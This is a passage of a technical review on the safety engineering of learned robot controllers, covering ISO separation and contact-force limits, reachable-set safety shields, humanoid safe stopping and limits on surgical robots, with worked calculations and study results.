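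Surgical robots need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which usually clears them after the manufacturer has shown that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for medical-device manufacturers that requires risk management during development. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes. The manufacturer can then retrain a network without a new application if it stays within the plan.

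### May a learned component perform a safety function?

In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman takes the strict view that AI may navigate but an independent system has to protect people. The standards give this view considerable support. DGUV points out that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI. The section's methods rely on checking code against a specification, which does not work for a neural network's learned weights.

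The required failure rates are also hard to reach. Suppose ten people an hour step into a robot's path and a network misses one in 10,000. That makes 0.001 misses an hour, a thousand times the upper limit for level d. To get below the limit, the network would have to miss fewer than one person in ten million. ISO 13849-1 does not define the PFH for errors of this kind, so the comparison only indicates the scale, but it shows why demonstrating such a rate by testing takes so much work. Adding a second network may not help much. If both learned from the same images, both may miss the same person in an unusual posture, and the calculation for independent chains no longer holds.

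Supporters of learned safety functions can answer that conventional ones, though reliable, perform the wrong task. A laser scanner detects that something is in the way, but not whether it is a child or a trolley, so the robot has to stop for both. Unnecessary stops also give workers a reason to bypass the equipment, an incentive that designers should minimise under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1. Some hazards also require recognition, such as distinguishing a surgeon's finger from the tissue beside it, which no simple sensor can do. European law accepts learned safety functions in principle, subject to independent assessment.

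ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) takes an intermediate position, sorting AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can apply to them. The standards can apply fully to some simple models. For more complex models, engineers may still be able to identify the properties the model needs and find methods to establish them. Where nobody knows such methods, the report gives no route to using the technology for safety. It also distinguishes AI systems that make safety decisions from those separated well enough that they cannot affect safety. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the TS 22440 series, to provide requirements as well as guidance.

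Whether the network needs a performance level depends on whether it can reduce the protection the scanner provides. If it can only make the corridor robot slow down earlier than the scanner would, and the scanner's protective zone stays the same, the robot is as safe as it was without the network, even when the network misses a person. Engineers can add such a function today without giving it a performance level. But the larger commercial gain comes from letting the network shrink the protective zone when it sees only a trolley. Mistaking a person for a trolley just once could then injure someone, so the network would need the same performance level as the scanner it overrules.

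## Robot arms working beside people

A scanner's protective zone has to be deep enough for the robot to stop before anyone entering the zone can reach it. For arms in a shared factory cell, ISO 10218 specifies how to calculate this distance. The standard allows an arm to keep moving near people in two main ways. In speed and separation monitoring, the arm has to stop before anyone can reach it. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them.

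### Speed and separation monitoring

The formula for the protective separation distance comes from the earlier specification ISO/TS 15066. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the arm reacts and brakes.
- S_r is the distance the arm covers before its brakes engage.
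- S_s is the arm's braking distance.
- C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, takes 0.15 s to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s², so that braking takes 0.4 s. The person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed that the standard ISO 13855 prescribes for such calculations, and 0.25 m covers C and both errors. Then

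- S_h = 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) = 0.88 m
- S_r = 1 × 0.15 = 0.15 m
- S_s = 1² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.20 m

and the total is 1.48 m. At half the speed, the arm needs only 0.94 m. A controller can also solve the formula for the speed and slow the arm down as the person approaches. In this example, the arm has to stand still once the person is within 0.49 m.

More than half of the 1.48 m is the distance the person is assumed to walk, so the result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a human speed of only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With a slow arm that stops in 0.15 s, this gives a distance of about 0.35 m. If the person moved at 1.6 m/s, the same arm would need 0.18 m more.

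### Power and force limiting

Some jobs require the person and the arm to work so close together that they will sometimes touch. The standard then limits the force and pressure of the contact and distinguishes blows from clamping. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the force of a blow rises quickly and falls as the body part recoils, while in clamping the body part is stuck, for example between the arm and a table, and the force builds more slowly and stays until the arm backs off. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* reports that clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots.

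ISO/TS 15066 set limits for 29 body regions, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 kept the values. Three of the regions are:

| Body region | Force, clamping | Force, blow | Pressure, clamping | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 280 N | 190 N/cm² | 0.49 J |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 180 N/cm² | 1.3 J |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 280 N | 120 N/cm² | 1.6 J |

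A robot arm must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. If it presses on someone with 140 N through a contact area of 1 cm², the pressure is 140 N/cm², which is within the limit for the hand but above the limit for the breastbone.

The energy column matters most to a controller, which can calculate the arm's kinetic energy before any contact happens. *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* explains the conversion. It treats the arm and the body part as two masses joined by a spring, whose stiffness k depends on the body region. The peak force is then

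F = √(2kE)

For the chest, k is 25,000 N/m, so 1.6 J produces about 283 N, roughly the force limit for a blow. If the arm acts on the person like a mass of 4.3 kg, it may move at up to 0.86 m/s where it could hit the chest and up to 0.48 m/s where it could hit a hand. The energy limit for the face is 0.11 J, so the arm may move at up to 0.23 m/s where it could hit the face.

*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that volunteers began to feel pain below the limits, which are meant to mark the onset of pain. They reached the most pain they could bear only above the limits, and even then very few of them had minor bruises. Contact within the limits may therefore hurt but is unlikely to do lasting damage.

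### The Thumm and Althoff shield

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied speed and separation monitoring to an arm that follows a learned policy. Five times a second, the policy chooses new target angles for the joints. A safety filter, which they call a shield, checks the resulting motion 250 times a second. Like Simplex with a stop as its backup, it needs no knowledge of how the policy works. Each check has four steps:

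1. Bound the person's position. The shield takes the measured positions of the person's joints and assumes that each can move in any direction at up to 2 m/s. After t seconds, a joint is somewhere in a ball whose radius is 2t metres plus the measurement error. The shield encloses everything each body part could occupy in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends.
2. Append a full stop. The shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of the intended movement and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path.
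3. Compute the space the arm will sweep. Another set of capsules encloses everything each link of the arm passes through until it comes to rest.
4. Compare the two. If no capsule of the arm meets a capsule of the person before the arm is at rest, the arm executes the 4 milliseconds of movement. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

The capsules in steps 1 and 3 are deliberate overestimates of the reachable sets of the person and the arm. The exact sets generally can't be calculated, and an overestimate can only make the arm stop too early.

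The proof uses the same induction as model predictive shielding to show that the arm always has a verified stop available. A person can still walk into the stopped arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision.

Hard braking keeps the person's reachable set small because the person has less time to move before the arm stops. A joint moving at its top speed of 2 rad/s stops in about 0.2 s under the shield's emergency limit of 10 rad/s², and a hand can move 0.4 m in that time. Under the gentler limit for normal motion, 2 rad/s², stopping would take 1 s and the hand could move 2 m, so the arm could hardly move while anyone was in the cell.

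Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, with a six-joint arm on a table and a motion-capture recording of a person who walks up and uses a wrench. They varied the person's starting position by up to 0.2 m and the starting time by up to a second. They trained each policy for 6,000 episodes, with or without the shield.

| Experiment | Measure | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
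| Random goals | Episodes with a dangerous collision | about 20% | 0 |
| Random goals | Goal reached, end of training | about 65% | about 65% |
| Person in the direct path | Episodes with a dangerous collision | nearly all at first, later about 25% | 0 |
| Person in the direct path | Goal reached | policy did not learn to | policy learned to go round |

With random goals, the unshielded policy learned slightly faster, but its 20% rate of dangerous collisions amounts to roughly 1,200 over the training run. The shielded arm's failures were mostly harmless. In about 10% of episodes the person walked into the stationary arm, and in about 25% the arm ran out of time, usually because the person was blocking the goal. A large penalty for collisions did not improve the unshielded policy.

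In the second experiment, the shield also helped the policy learn. A collision ended the episode, so the unshielded policy rarely got far enough to find a way around the person. The shielded arm stopped instead of colliding, so the episode continued.

The zero collisions confirm that the software met the proof's guarantee, at least for variations of a single recording. The recorded person also could not react to the arm, whereas a real worker might flinch or push it away.

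### Allowing harmless contact

An arm that must always stop before contact stands still much of the time when someone works at the same table. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends the method to power and force limiting. Its SARA shield keeps the reachable sets and the appended stop, but also allows a movement if the arm is slow enough wherever it could touch someone. The speed limit depends on whether the contact could clamp the person.

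To rule out clamping, the shield checks whether a surface or another link of the arm could trap the body part. Clamping is impossible if the person's reachable set does not touch such a surface, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point of the link is moving away from the surface. The last condition covers every point, not only the nearest, because a rotating link can move away from the surface at one end and toward it at the other. If the shield cannot rule out clamping, it applies the stricter limit.

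An edged tool may carry at most 0.02 J if it could clamp a hand, but up to 0.375 J if the hand is free to recoil. The limits for sharp shapes come from skin-damage tests on animal dewclaws, and Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves the same way.

To measure the gain in speed, they recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks, solving a puzzle and driving screws at the robot's table while the arm stood still. They then simulated how much of its planned path the arm would have completed under each method, compared with an arm that never slowed down. The table gives averages for a blunt tool over 30 three-minute recordings.

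| Method | Path completed | Proof under the shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Monitoring as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The two methods that cap speed have no safety proof, because even a light arm moving at 0.25 m/s can injure someone if its tool is sharp. On a real arm with an edged tool, the SARA shield completed 93.7% of the path and the 2022 method completed 55.9%, close to the simulated figures.

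The improvement from 82.3% to about 92.5% was the same for blunt and sharp tools. This is puzzling because the energy limits for blunt tools are the same with and without clamping, so telling the two cases apart should help only with sharp tools.

Thumm and colleagues also measured the contacts. For clamping, they drove the arm into a certified force gauge five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. For free contact, the arm struck a pendulum with a mass of 1.1 to 6.1 kg, and the energy transferred to the pendulum always stayed below the set threshold.

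The proof covers only the initial force peak. To keep the arm from continuing to squeeze, the researchers added a force sensor and a reaction that takes effect within 100 milliseconds. Without this reaction, an arm could stay within the energy limit and still hold a trapped hand against the table.

Industrial projects have begun to use these limits. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checked the recorded motions of a deployed robot against them. In the zone where the robot slows down for people, its energy peaked at 0.295 J, below the 0.49 J allowed for a hand. This check covers motions the robot has already made, whereas a shield checks each new motion before the arm executes it.

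### ISO 10218 as a barrier function

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, wrote the separation rule as a control barrier function:

h = d_min − C

Here C is 0.25 m and d_min is the smallest distance between the person and the arm during an imagined emergency stop. In this stop, the arm continues at its current speed for a reaction time of 0.15 s, then brakes at 2.5 m/s². The person's speed and acceleration come from live measurements, and the calculation assumes that this acceleration stays constant until the arm stops. A filter then keeps h from falling too fast, as with any barrier function.

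This prediction is much less cautious than the usual formula. Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s towards a person standing still 0.8 m away. It would cover 0.35 m while stopping, so d_min is 0.45 m and h is 0.20 m. The arm may therefore continue. The usual formula, which always assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, would limit the arm to about 0.36 m/s. But if the person stepped forward at 1.6 m/s at that moment, the arm would still be moving at about 0.57 m/s when they met.

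Parma and colleagues compared two versions of the filter against the usual formula, using the same recorded human motion and 15,000 seconds of simulated pick-and-place work. One version could swerve freely around the person, and the other had to stay near its planned path and mainly adjusted its speed.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 41 | 100% |
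| Barrier function, free to swerve | 994 | 62.9% |
| Barrier function, kept near the path | 789 | 92.9% |

The second version completed 19 times as many laps as the usual formula, and its average path error was 63% smaller than that of the version that could swerve. Swerving can be dangerous in a factory cell because the arm may hit a fixture or surprise the worker.

However, in the test on a real arm, with a camera tracking the person, the arm broke the hard limit. The published plot shows that h was negative at times while the arm was still moving towards the person. Parma and colleagues explain that the person's motion changed faster than the estimate, and that the arm could not reverse immediately. They suggest using a larger C. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" therefore holds only if people accelerate as predicted. Part of the gain in laps comes from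 giving up the worst-case assumption.

### What the guarantees assume

The reachable-set methods don't need to predict what a person will do, but they must assume a maximum speed for the person's movements. The 2022 shield uses 2 m/s and the SARA shield uses 1.6 m/s, both from ISO 13855. A startled person can move a hand faster than either. If the arm takes 0.2 s to stop, a hand moving at 3 m/s ends up 0.2 m outside the set that the 2022 shield calculated.

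The arm also has to follow its planned path. Thumm and Althoff assumed that it does so exactly, while the SARA shield allows for deviations up to a known maximum. Both methods need a measurement of the person's position with a known maximum error, which a motion-tracking system provided in the real-arm tests.

The SARA shield also depends on a correct model of the arm's masses and shape. If the gripper picks up a 2 kg part that is missing from the model, the arm carries an extra 0.23 J of kinetic energy at 0.48 m/s, nearly half the limit for a hand. Someone has to specify what kind of tool is attached, because if the shield treats an edged tool as blunt, the tool could clamp a hand with about 25 times the permitted energy. Neither method accounts for a workpiece that slips out of the gripper and flies into or falls on someone.

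The SARA shield assumes that people will not hurt themselves by moving into the arm. If an arm moves at 0.48 m/s and a hand comes towards it at 1.6 m/s, they meet at 2.08 m/s, and the collision has nearly 19 times the energy of one with a stationary hand. The 2022 shield avoids this problem because its arm stops before contact.

### Do worst-case bounds stop the arm too often?

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German system integrators, the engineers who install these systems, in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

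The measurements support them on fixed zones. An arm that completes 6.8% of its path is useless, although the tasks in that test kept people within its reach almost all the time. But the arm completed 92.6% with the SARA shield, which still assumes that a person may move in any direction at full walking speed. Most of the lost time therefore came from ignoring where each body part was and from forbidding harmless contact.

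The gains in real production have been smaller so far. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked and stood around two working factory cells, then calculated which protective field would waste the least time. A larger field lets the arm move faster but makes it stop more often for passers-by, while a smaller one forces it to move more slowly or brake harder. In one cell, they could reduce the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m without breaking the separation rule, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. They used the camera only to advise the safety engineer, so its errors could not weaken the protection.

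A learned policy can also avoid some interventions by planning for them. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) describes a planner that predicts when its own shield would override it and chooses a route that makes this less likely. In simulated driving among recorded human drivers, it performed at least 16% better than a comparable planner that did not account for the shield, with the same shield active in both cases. The method is not specific to cars, but it would need separate testing on a robot arm working beside a person.

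Replacing the worst case with a learned prediction saves more space but weakens the guarantee. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a person's movements from camera images. They used its errors on other recordings to decide how large a region to draw around each prediction. The median region had 7.6 times less volume than one based on a constant human speed of 2 m/s. The estimated upper bound on dangerous failures rose from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is just within the band for performance level d.

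That bound is a chance constraint. It applies only to people who move like those in the test data, from which the researchers removed every motion faster than 2 m/s. They also point out that the system does not qualify for level d on its failure rate alone, because it has a single channel and no redundant hardware.

Even a proven improvement may not be adopted in factories. Bajrami and colleagues found no test customers beyond their two partners, and both partners were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

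## Robots for which stopping can itself cause harm

Nearly every backup described so far ends with the robot at rest. That works for a factory arm or the corridor robot because it stays where it is once stopped. But a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, and a motionless instrument inside a patient can tear tissue that moves against it. For such robots, engineers look for what the self-driving car field calls a minimum-risk condition, the equivalent of a car parked on the hard shoulder. The movement to reach it, called a minimum-risk manoeuvre, can also go wrong.

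### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

A 30 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases about 147 joules. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but the contact limit for the breastbone is 1.6 joules. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve kinds of accident. In the most common kind, with 18 events, the robot fell onto a person. Another 6 events happened during a stop or restart.

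Freezing the joints does not solve the problem, because a walking robot has momentum. In the simplest model, a single mass on a weightless leg, a robot moving at speed v with its centre of mass at height h can come to rest only if it puts its foot on the capture point, which lies

v√(h/g)

ahead of the centre of mass, where g is 9.81 m/s². At 0.8 m/s and a height of 0.7 m, that is 0.21 m. If the stop command arrives while the foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step before it can stand still.

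### The fail-passive gap

Ding, Cui and colleagues, engineers at Siemens, named this problem the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (August 2026). Standards such as ISO 13849-1 are written on the assumption that a machine is safe once its power is off, but a humanoid is safe only while its balancing controller works. To find out where certification fails, they built everything around the robot from certified parts and examined what still could not be certified.

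Their cell measured 3 by 1.5 m and contained a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes along a conveyor. The safety chain had three parts:

- **Detection:** A light curtain monitors the cell's open side, and there is an emergency-stop button.
- **Evaluation:** A safety-rated controller outside the robot decides when to stop and sends the command by a safety-rated wireless protocol. If the messages cease, a watchdog timer makes the robot stop anyway.
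- **Reaction:** Software on the robot's own computer receives the command and tells the walking controller to stand still. The robot moves again only after a person resets the system.

A Siemens reference design for conventional machines has the same three parts. Its reaction part is two monitored contactors (switches that cut the power) with a rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and the whole chain meets performance level e. In the humanoid, the wireless link, the receiving software and the walking controller replace the contactors. The robot's computer is not safety-rated, and nobody has established a failure rate for the walking controller, so the complete stop has no performance level, however good the light curtain is.

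Ding and colleagues also added up the delays.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a watchdog limit of 192 ms |
| Robot's software reacts | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced stop | 300–1,000 ms |

They give a worst case of about 1.1 s, assuming the message takes 39 ms, or 1.27 s if it takes as long as the watchdog allows. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 m or 2.0 m in these times, and the humanoid may be walking towards them. Both distances exceed the cell's shorter side. Most of the delay is the time the robot takes to stop, which nobody can certify yet.

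In the feasibility test, the engineers interrupted communication in four ways, such as disconnecting the antenna, and repeated each three times. The robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. Twelve stops without a fall are encouraging, but the true fall rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). The test plan also included people breaking the light curtain and pressing the emergency stop while the robot walked or handled a cube, but the study reports no outcomes for these.

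Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the balanced halt to stop category 1, in which a machine brakes under power and then switches off. Category 2, in which the power stays on, seems a better match because the robot needs power to remain standing. The category matters because ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, accepts only category 1 and category 0, the immediate removal of power.

### A safety standard still in draft

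The existing standards do not cover balancing robots. According to the proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial settings.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements may still change considerably. It covers the robot itself, and a second part will cover integrating the robot into a workplace. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard.

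The draft applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, and it leaves out medical robots. A humanoid carrying supplies through a hospital ward would therefore need other rules. The closest standard is probably the revised ISO 13482, which ISO listed as a final draft awaiting approval.

### A learned fallback controller for a humanoid

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied a fallback policy that brings a G1 into a stable standing posture. The policy cannot succeed from every state, so they trained a second network, the monitor, to estimate

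V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches the standing posture within a set time and neither falls nor collides on the way)

when the fallback starts in state x. They recorded the real robot fetching an object from a conveyor cart and carrying it to another place. In simulation, they then started the fallback from many moments in these recordings and noted whether it succeeded. The training method, PRISM, takes more samples where the monitor's predictions are poor.

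The fallback failed from about 35% of the states sampled evenly along the real robot's runs. Most of the danger came while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The fallback policy receives no information about its surroundings, and Sun and colleagues explain that in simulation it typically failed when the upper body collided with something while the legs stood still. An emergency stop at the wrong moment could therefore swing an arm into the conveyor or a person beside it.

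On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but would have raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, higher friction between the feet and the floor cut the share of unsafe states it recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot is more likely to trip when it brakes if its feet cannot slip.

Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can meet safety integrity level 2, roughly equivalent to performance level d, because a stricter threshold raised its accuracy on unsafe states above 99% in simulation. This argument is weak because accuracy on sampled states is not a rate of dangerous failures per hour and does not account for faults in the computer or the sensors. At that threshold, the monitor also rejected 38% of the safe states. Three of the Siemens engineers worked on both studies, and the later study describes the monitor's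 output as a probability that is not a certifiable guarantee. Connecting the monitor to a switch that triggers the fallback remains future work.

Other researchers accept that the robot will sometimes fall and try to soften the impact. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), leaving the joints without torque produced the highest impact accelerations of the methods compared. In *SafeFall* (2025), Meng, Liu and colleagues trained one network to recognise an unavoidable fall about 0.4 s before impact and another to control the fall. In simulation, the peak contact force was 68% lower than when the walking controller kept running. On a real G1, the peak impulse was 22% lower than with joints that only resisted motion.

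These methods protect the robot. Meng and colleagues' reward gives by far the greatest weight to the robot's head and hands and has no term for a person nearby. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that a padded humanoid survived more than thirty falls. Padding may also soften the blow if a robot falls on a bystander, but they would still bear the robot's weight.

### Instruments inside a patient

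Organs move with every breath and heartbeat, so an instrument that stays still can injure them. If the instrument holds its position against tissue with a stiffness of 0.5 N per millimetre and the patient's breathing moves the tissue 10 mm towards it, the force rises by 5 N. That is above the 4 N that the suturing trial mentioned earlier used as its threshold for potential damage. Withdrawing the instrument can also injure the patient. If its jaws are closed on tissue, pulling back tears the tissue, and if they are holding a bleeding vessel shut, opening them lets it bleed.

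When the force gets too high, it is often better for the instrument to yield and follow the tissue, which keeps the force small. A simple force limit that locks the joints instead could cause more harm. But yielding requires power, a working force measurement and a controller, just as standing does for a humanoid.

In keyhole surgery, the instrument also passes through a trocar, a short tube in the abdominal wall. A rigid shaft can tilt in two directions about this point, rotate, and slide in and out, but it must not move sideways there because that would strain the wall. The da Vinci surgical robot's arm geometry keeps the entry point fixed without relying on software. General-purpose arms have to keep it fixed through their controllers, so a safe retreat requires coordinating several joints.

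Virtual fixtures are limits in software on where an instrument may go. A forbidden region works like an invisible wall. When the tip reaches the boundary, the controller removes the part of the commanded motion that points into the region and leaves the rest. A guided path works more like a ruler. If f is the force of the surgeon's hand on the handle, the controller can move the tool at

velocity = k(f_along + c·f_across)

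where the two terms are the parts of the force along and across the path, k converts force into speed, and c lies between 0 and 1. With k = 5 mm/s per newton and c = 0.2, a push of 4 N along the path and 3 N across it moves the tool 20 mm/s forwards but only 3 mm/s sideways. At c = 0 the tool cannot leave the path at all, while any larger value makes the path a soft constraint. A policy's command can take the place of the surgeon's force in the same formula.

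Such fixtures suit bone particularly well because bone is rigid, which lets the robot track it and move the boundary with it. Stryker's Mako robot for joint replacement, for example, keeps the surgeon's cutting tool within the planned area. Soft tissue can shift, so a region that protected an artery may later cover something else. Even a correctly placed fixture limits only the instrument's motion and cannot keep tissue from moving into the instrument.

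### Learned surgical systems and the limits around them

Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. The best-known learned system in research is the Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy (*SRT-H*, 2025), in which one network chooses the next step in words and another turns those words into motion. It completed part of a gallbladder removal without human help on all eight pig organs in the test, none of which it had seen before. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The robot also accepts spoken corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left", according to The Robot Report.

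The organs came from dead animals, so they did not breathe or bleed, and a pause at any moment would have been harmless. Errors may still require a deliberate recovery movement. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of more than 18,000 demonstrations of the clipping and cutting phase of this operation, includes such recoveries. A policy can learn recovery movements from these examples, but they do not prove from which states the movements work.

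Live animals are a harder test. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments. Two robot arms then attempted the operation on four other live rabbits and completed it in three. All four survived the week of observation. The policy was in control for only 66 seconds in total, and the surgeon had to indicate to it which phase of the operation it was in. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 75%.

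Several limits applied regardless of the policy's output:

- The system would abort if the instrument's shaft moved more than 5 mm from the entry point. Under the policy, the largest error was 0.84 mm. Every excess over 5 mm that day happened while a person was steering the robot.
- A separate check on the arm's joint limits could stop the robot. In the fourth rabbit it did so at handover, before the policy had moved anything, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand.
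- Current for cutting tissue flowed only after two consecutive requests above a threshold, with the instrument's jaws closed, the system armed and an operator's interlock released.
- The surgeon could take control at any moment.

The current is easier to handle than the motion because it can be switched off safely. The surgeon was the backup for the motion. The controller allowed speeds of up to 50 mm/s, so an instrument at full speed would travel 25 mm if the surgeon took half a second to react. A handover also requires someone who is watching and knows what the instrument is holding.

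To choose a backup automatically, the robot would have to detect the phase of the operation, because a grasper holding tissue must retreat differently from an empty one. Yee and colleagues trained a network to recognise the phase from the camera image, but during the live operations its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time.

Robots that learn to assist surgeons have less dangerous jobs but still need corrections. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a robot held the thread while a surgeon sewed artificial tissue. It handled 23 of 25 stitches correctly. In the other two, the gripper was so far off target that the surgeon had to put down an instrument and correct it by hand.

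*Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested a policy that steers a surgical camera on spoken instructions. It succeeded in 51 of 60 tasks, ranging from 5 out of 10 for levelling the horizon to 10 out of 10 for "stop". Ten successes in ten attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, which is far too high for a safety function, so a stop button should bypass the network. *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of learned endoscope control in pig windpipes, counts emergency stops separately from ordinary failures. Other trials should do the same, because a single success rate doesn't show how often a robot needed an emergency stop.

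### Exoskeletons, patient hoists and delivery robots

If a powered exoskeleton for a paralysed person goes limp, the wearer's knees buckle. Vanderbilt University's design, which became the commercial Indego, has knee brakes that stay open only while they receive power. When the power fails, the knees lock and the device works like ordinary leg braces. The brakes make a power failure much less dangerous and need no software to do so, although a wearer caught mid-step may still need crutches or a helper to avoid a fall.

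Stopping a robot that lifts patients can also cause harm, because releasing the motors could drop the patient and locking the motors leaves the patient hanging. Electric hoists commonly have a drive that holds the load without power and a manual release that lowers the patient slowly. The minimum-risk condition is a patient on a bed or chair, and the manual release lets staff get the patient there even if the electronics have failed.

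Hospital delivery robots can usually just stop, but one that stops in the middle of a corridor can block a bed on its way to an emergency. If the corridor robot is 0.6 m wide and the corridor is 2.4 m wide, it leaves 0.9 m on either side, too little for a bed 1 m wide. Against the wall, it would leave 1.8 m. The robot should therefore stop first, to protect anyone in front of it, and then creep to the wall with its scanner still active. If it cannot, staff need to be able to push it aside, which requires a brake release they can find quickly.

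### What the backup has to guarantee

The proofs for Simplex and model predictive shielding still hold if a minimum-risk manoeuvre replaces the stop, provided that the manoeuvre works from every state in which the monitor might trigger it and the robot can then stay in the minimum-risk condition until help arrives. An estimated probability such as Sun and colleagues' V(x) supports only a chance constraint, which is only as reliable as the estimate.

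A blended controller needs the same proof. The safe blends described earlier give the backup controller full weight at the edge of its certified set, but for an unverified fallback that edge is unknown. If a blend had handed control to Sun and colleagues' fallback at a random moment in the recorded runs, the robot would have fallen or hit something about a third of the time, even with the fallback at full weight.

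Giving the fallback partial weight can be worse. The humanoid walking at 0.8 m/s has its capture point 0.21 m ahead. To keep walking, the task controller places the foot short of that point, for example at 0.11 m, while the fallback places it at 0.21 m. An equal blend places it at 0.16 m. In the simple model, the 5 cm gap between the foot and the capture point grows to about a third of a metre within half a second, so the robot does not come to rest and has to take another step that neither controller planned.

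The same question arises when a robot shares control with a person. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a scheme that divides control between the surgeon and the robot according to the robot's certainty. If certainty drops while the surgeon is looking at another screen, most of the control passes to someone who is not steering. The system would have to keep the instrument in a low-risk state until it confirms that the surgeon has taken over.

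Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends testing industrial robots by withdrawing their permission to act at random points in a task and comparing what they do with the approved exit plan. For a humanoid, those points should include the middle of a step and times when its hands are inside a machine.

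## What proofs and tests can show about the learned policy itself

The fallback that Sun and colleagues studied for a humanoid is itself a learned policy, with no simpler controller behind it. Engineers therefore have to establish whether the network is safe before such a robot starts work. They can try to prove it from the network's weights and a model of the robot, or they can run the policy many times and count the failures. A proof covers every state in a region, including states that no test reached, but so far it works only for small networks and simple robots. Tests work for any policy, but one that never fails in testing could still fail at some rate.

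### Bounding a network's output

Testing checks only the inputs an engineer tries, not the ones in between, whereas a verifier computes limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs at once.

Suppose a toy network reads the gap g to a person, somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7 m, and commands braking at

b = 3 − 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂

where h₁ = max(0, 10(g − 0.6)) and h₂ = max(0, 10(0.6 − g)) are its two neurons. The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, is the most common building block of such networks. The robot must brake at 2.4 m/s² or more. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the crudest calculation gives b ≥ 2 and proves nothing. But the two neurons are never active at the same time, and the true minimum is 2.5.

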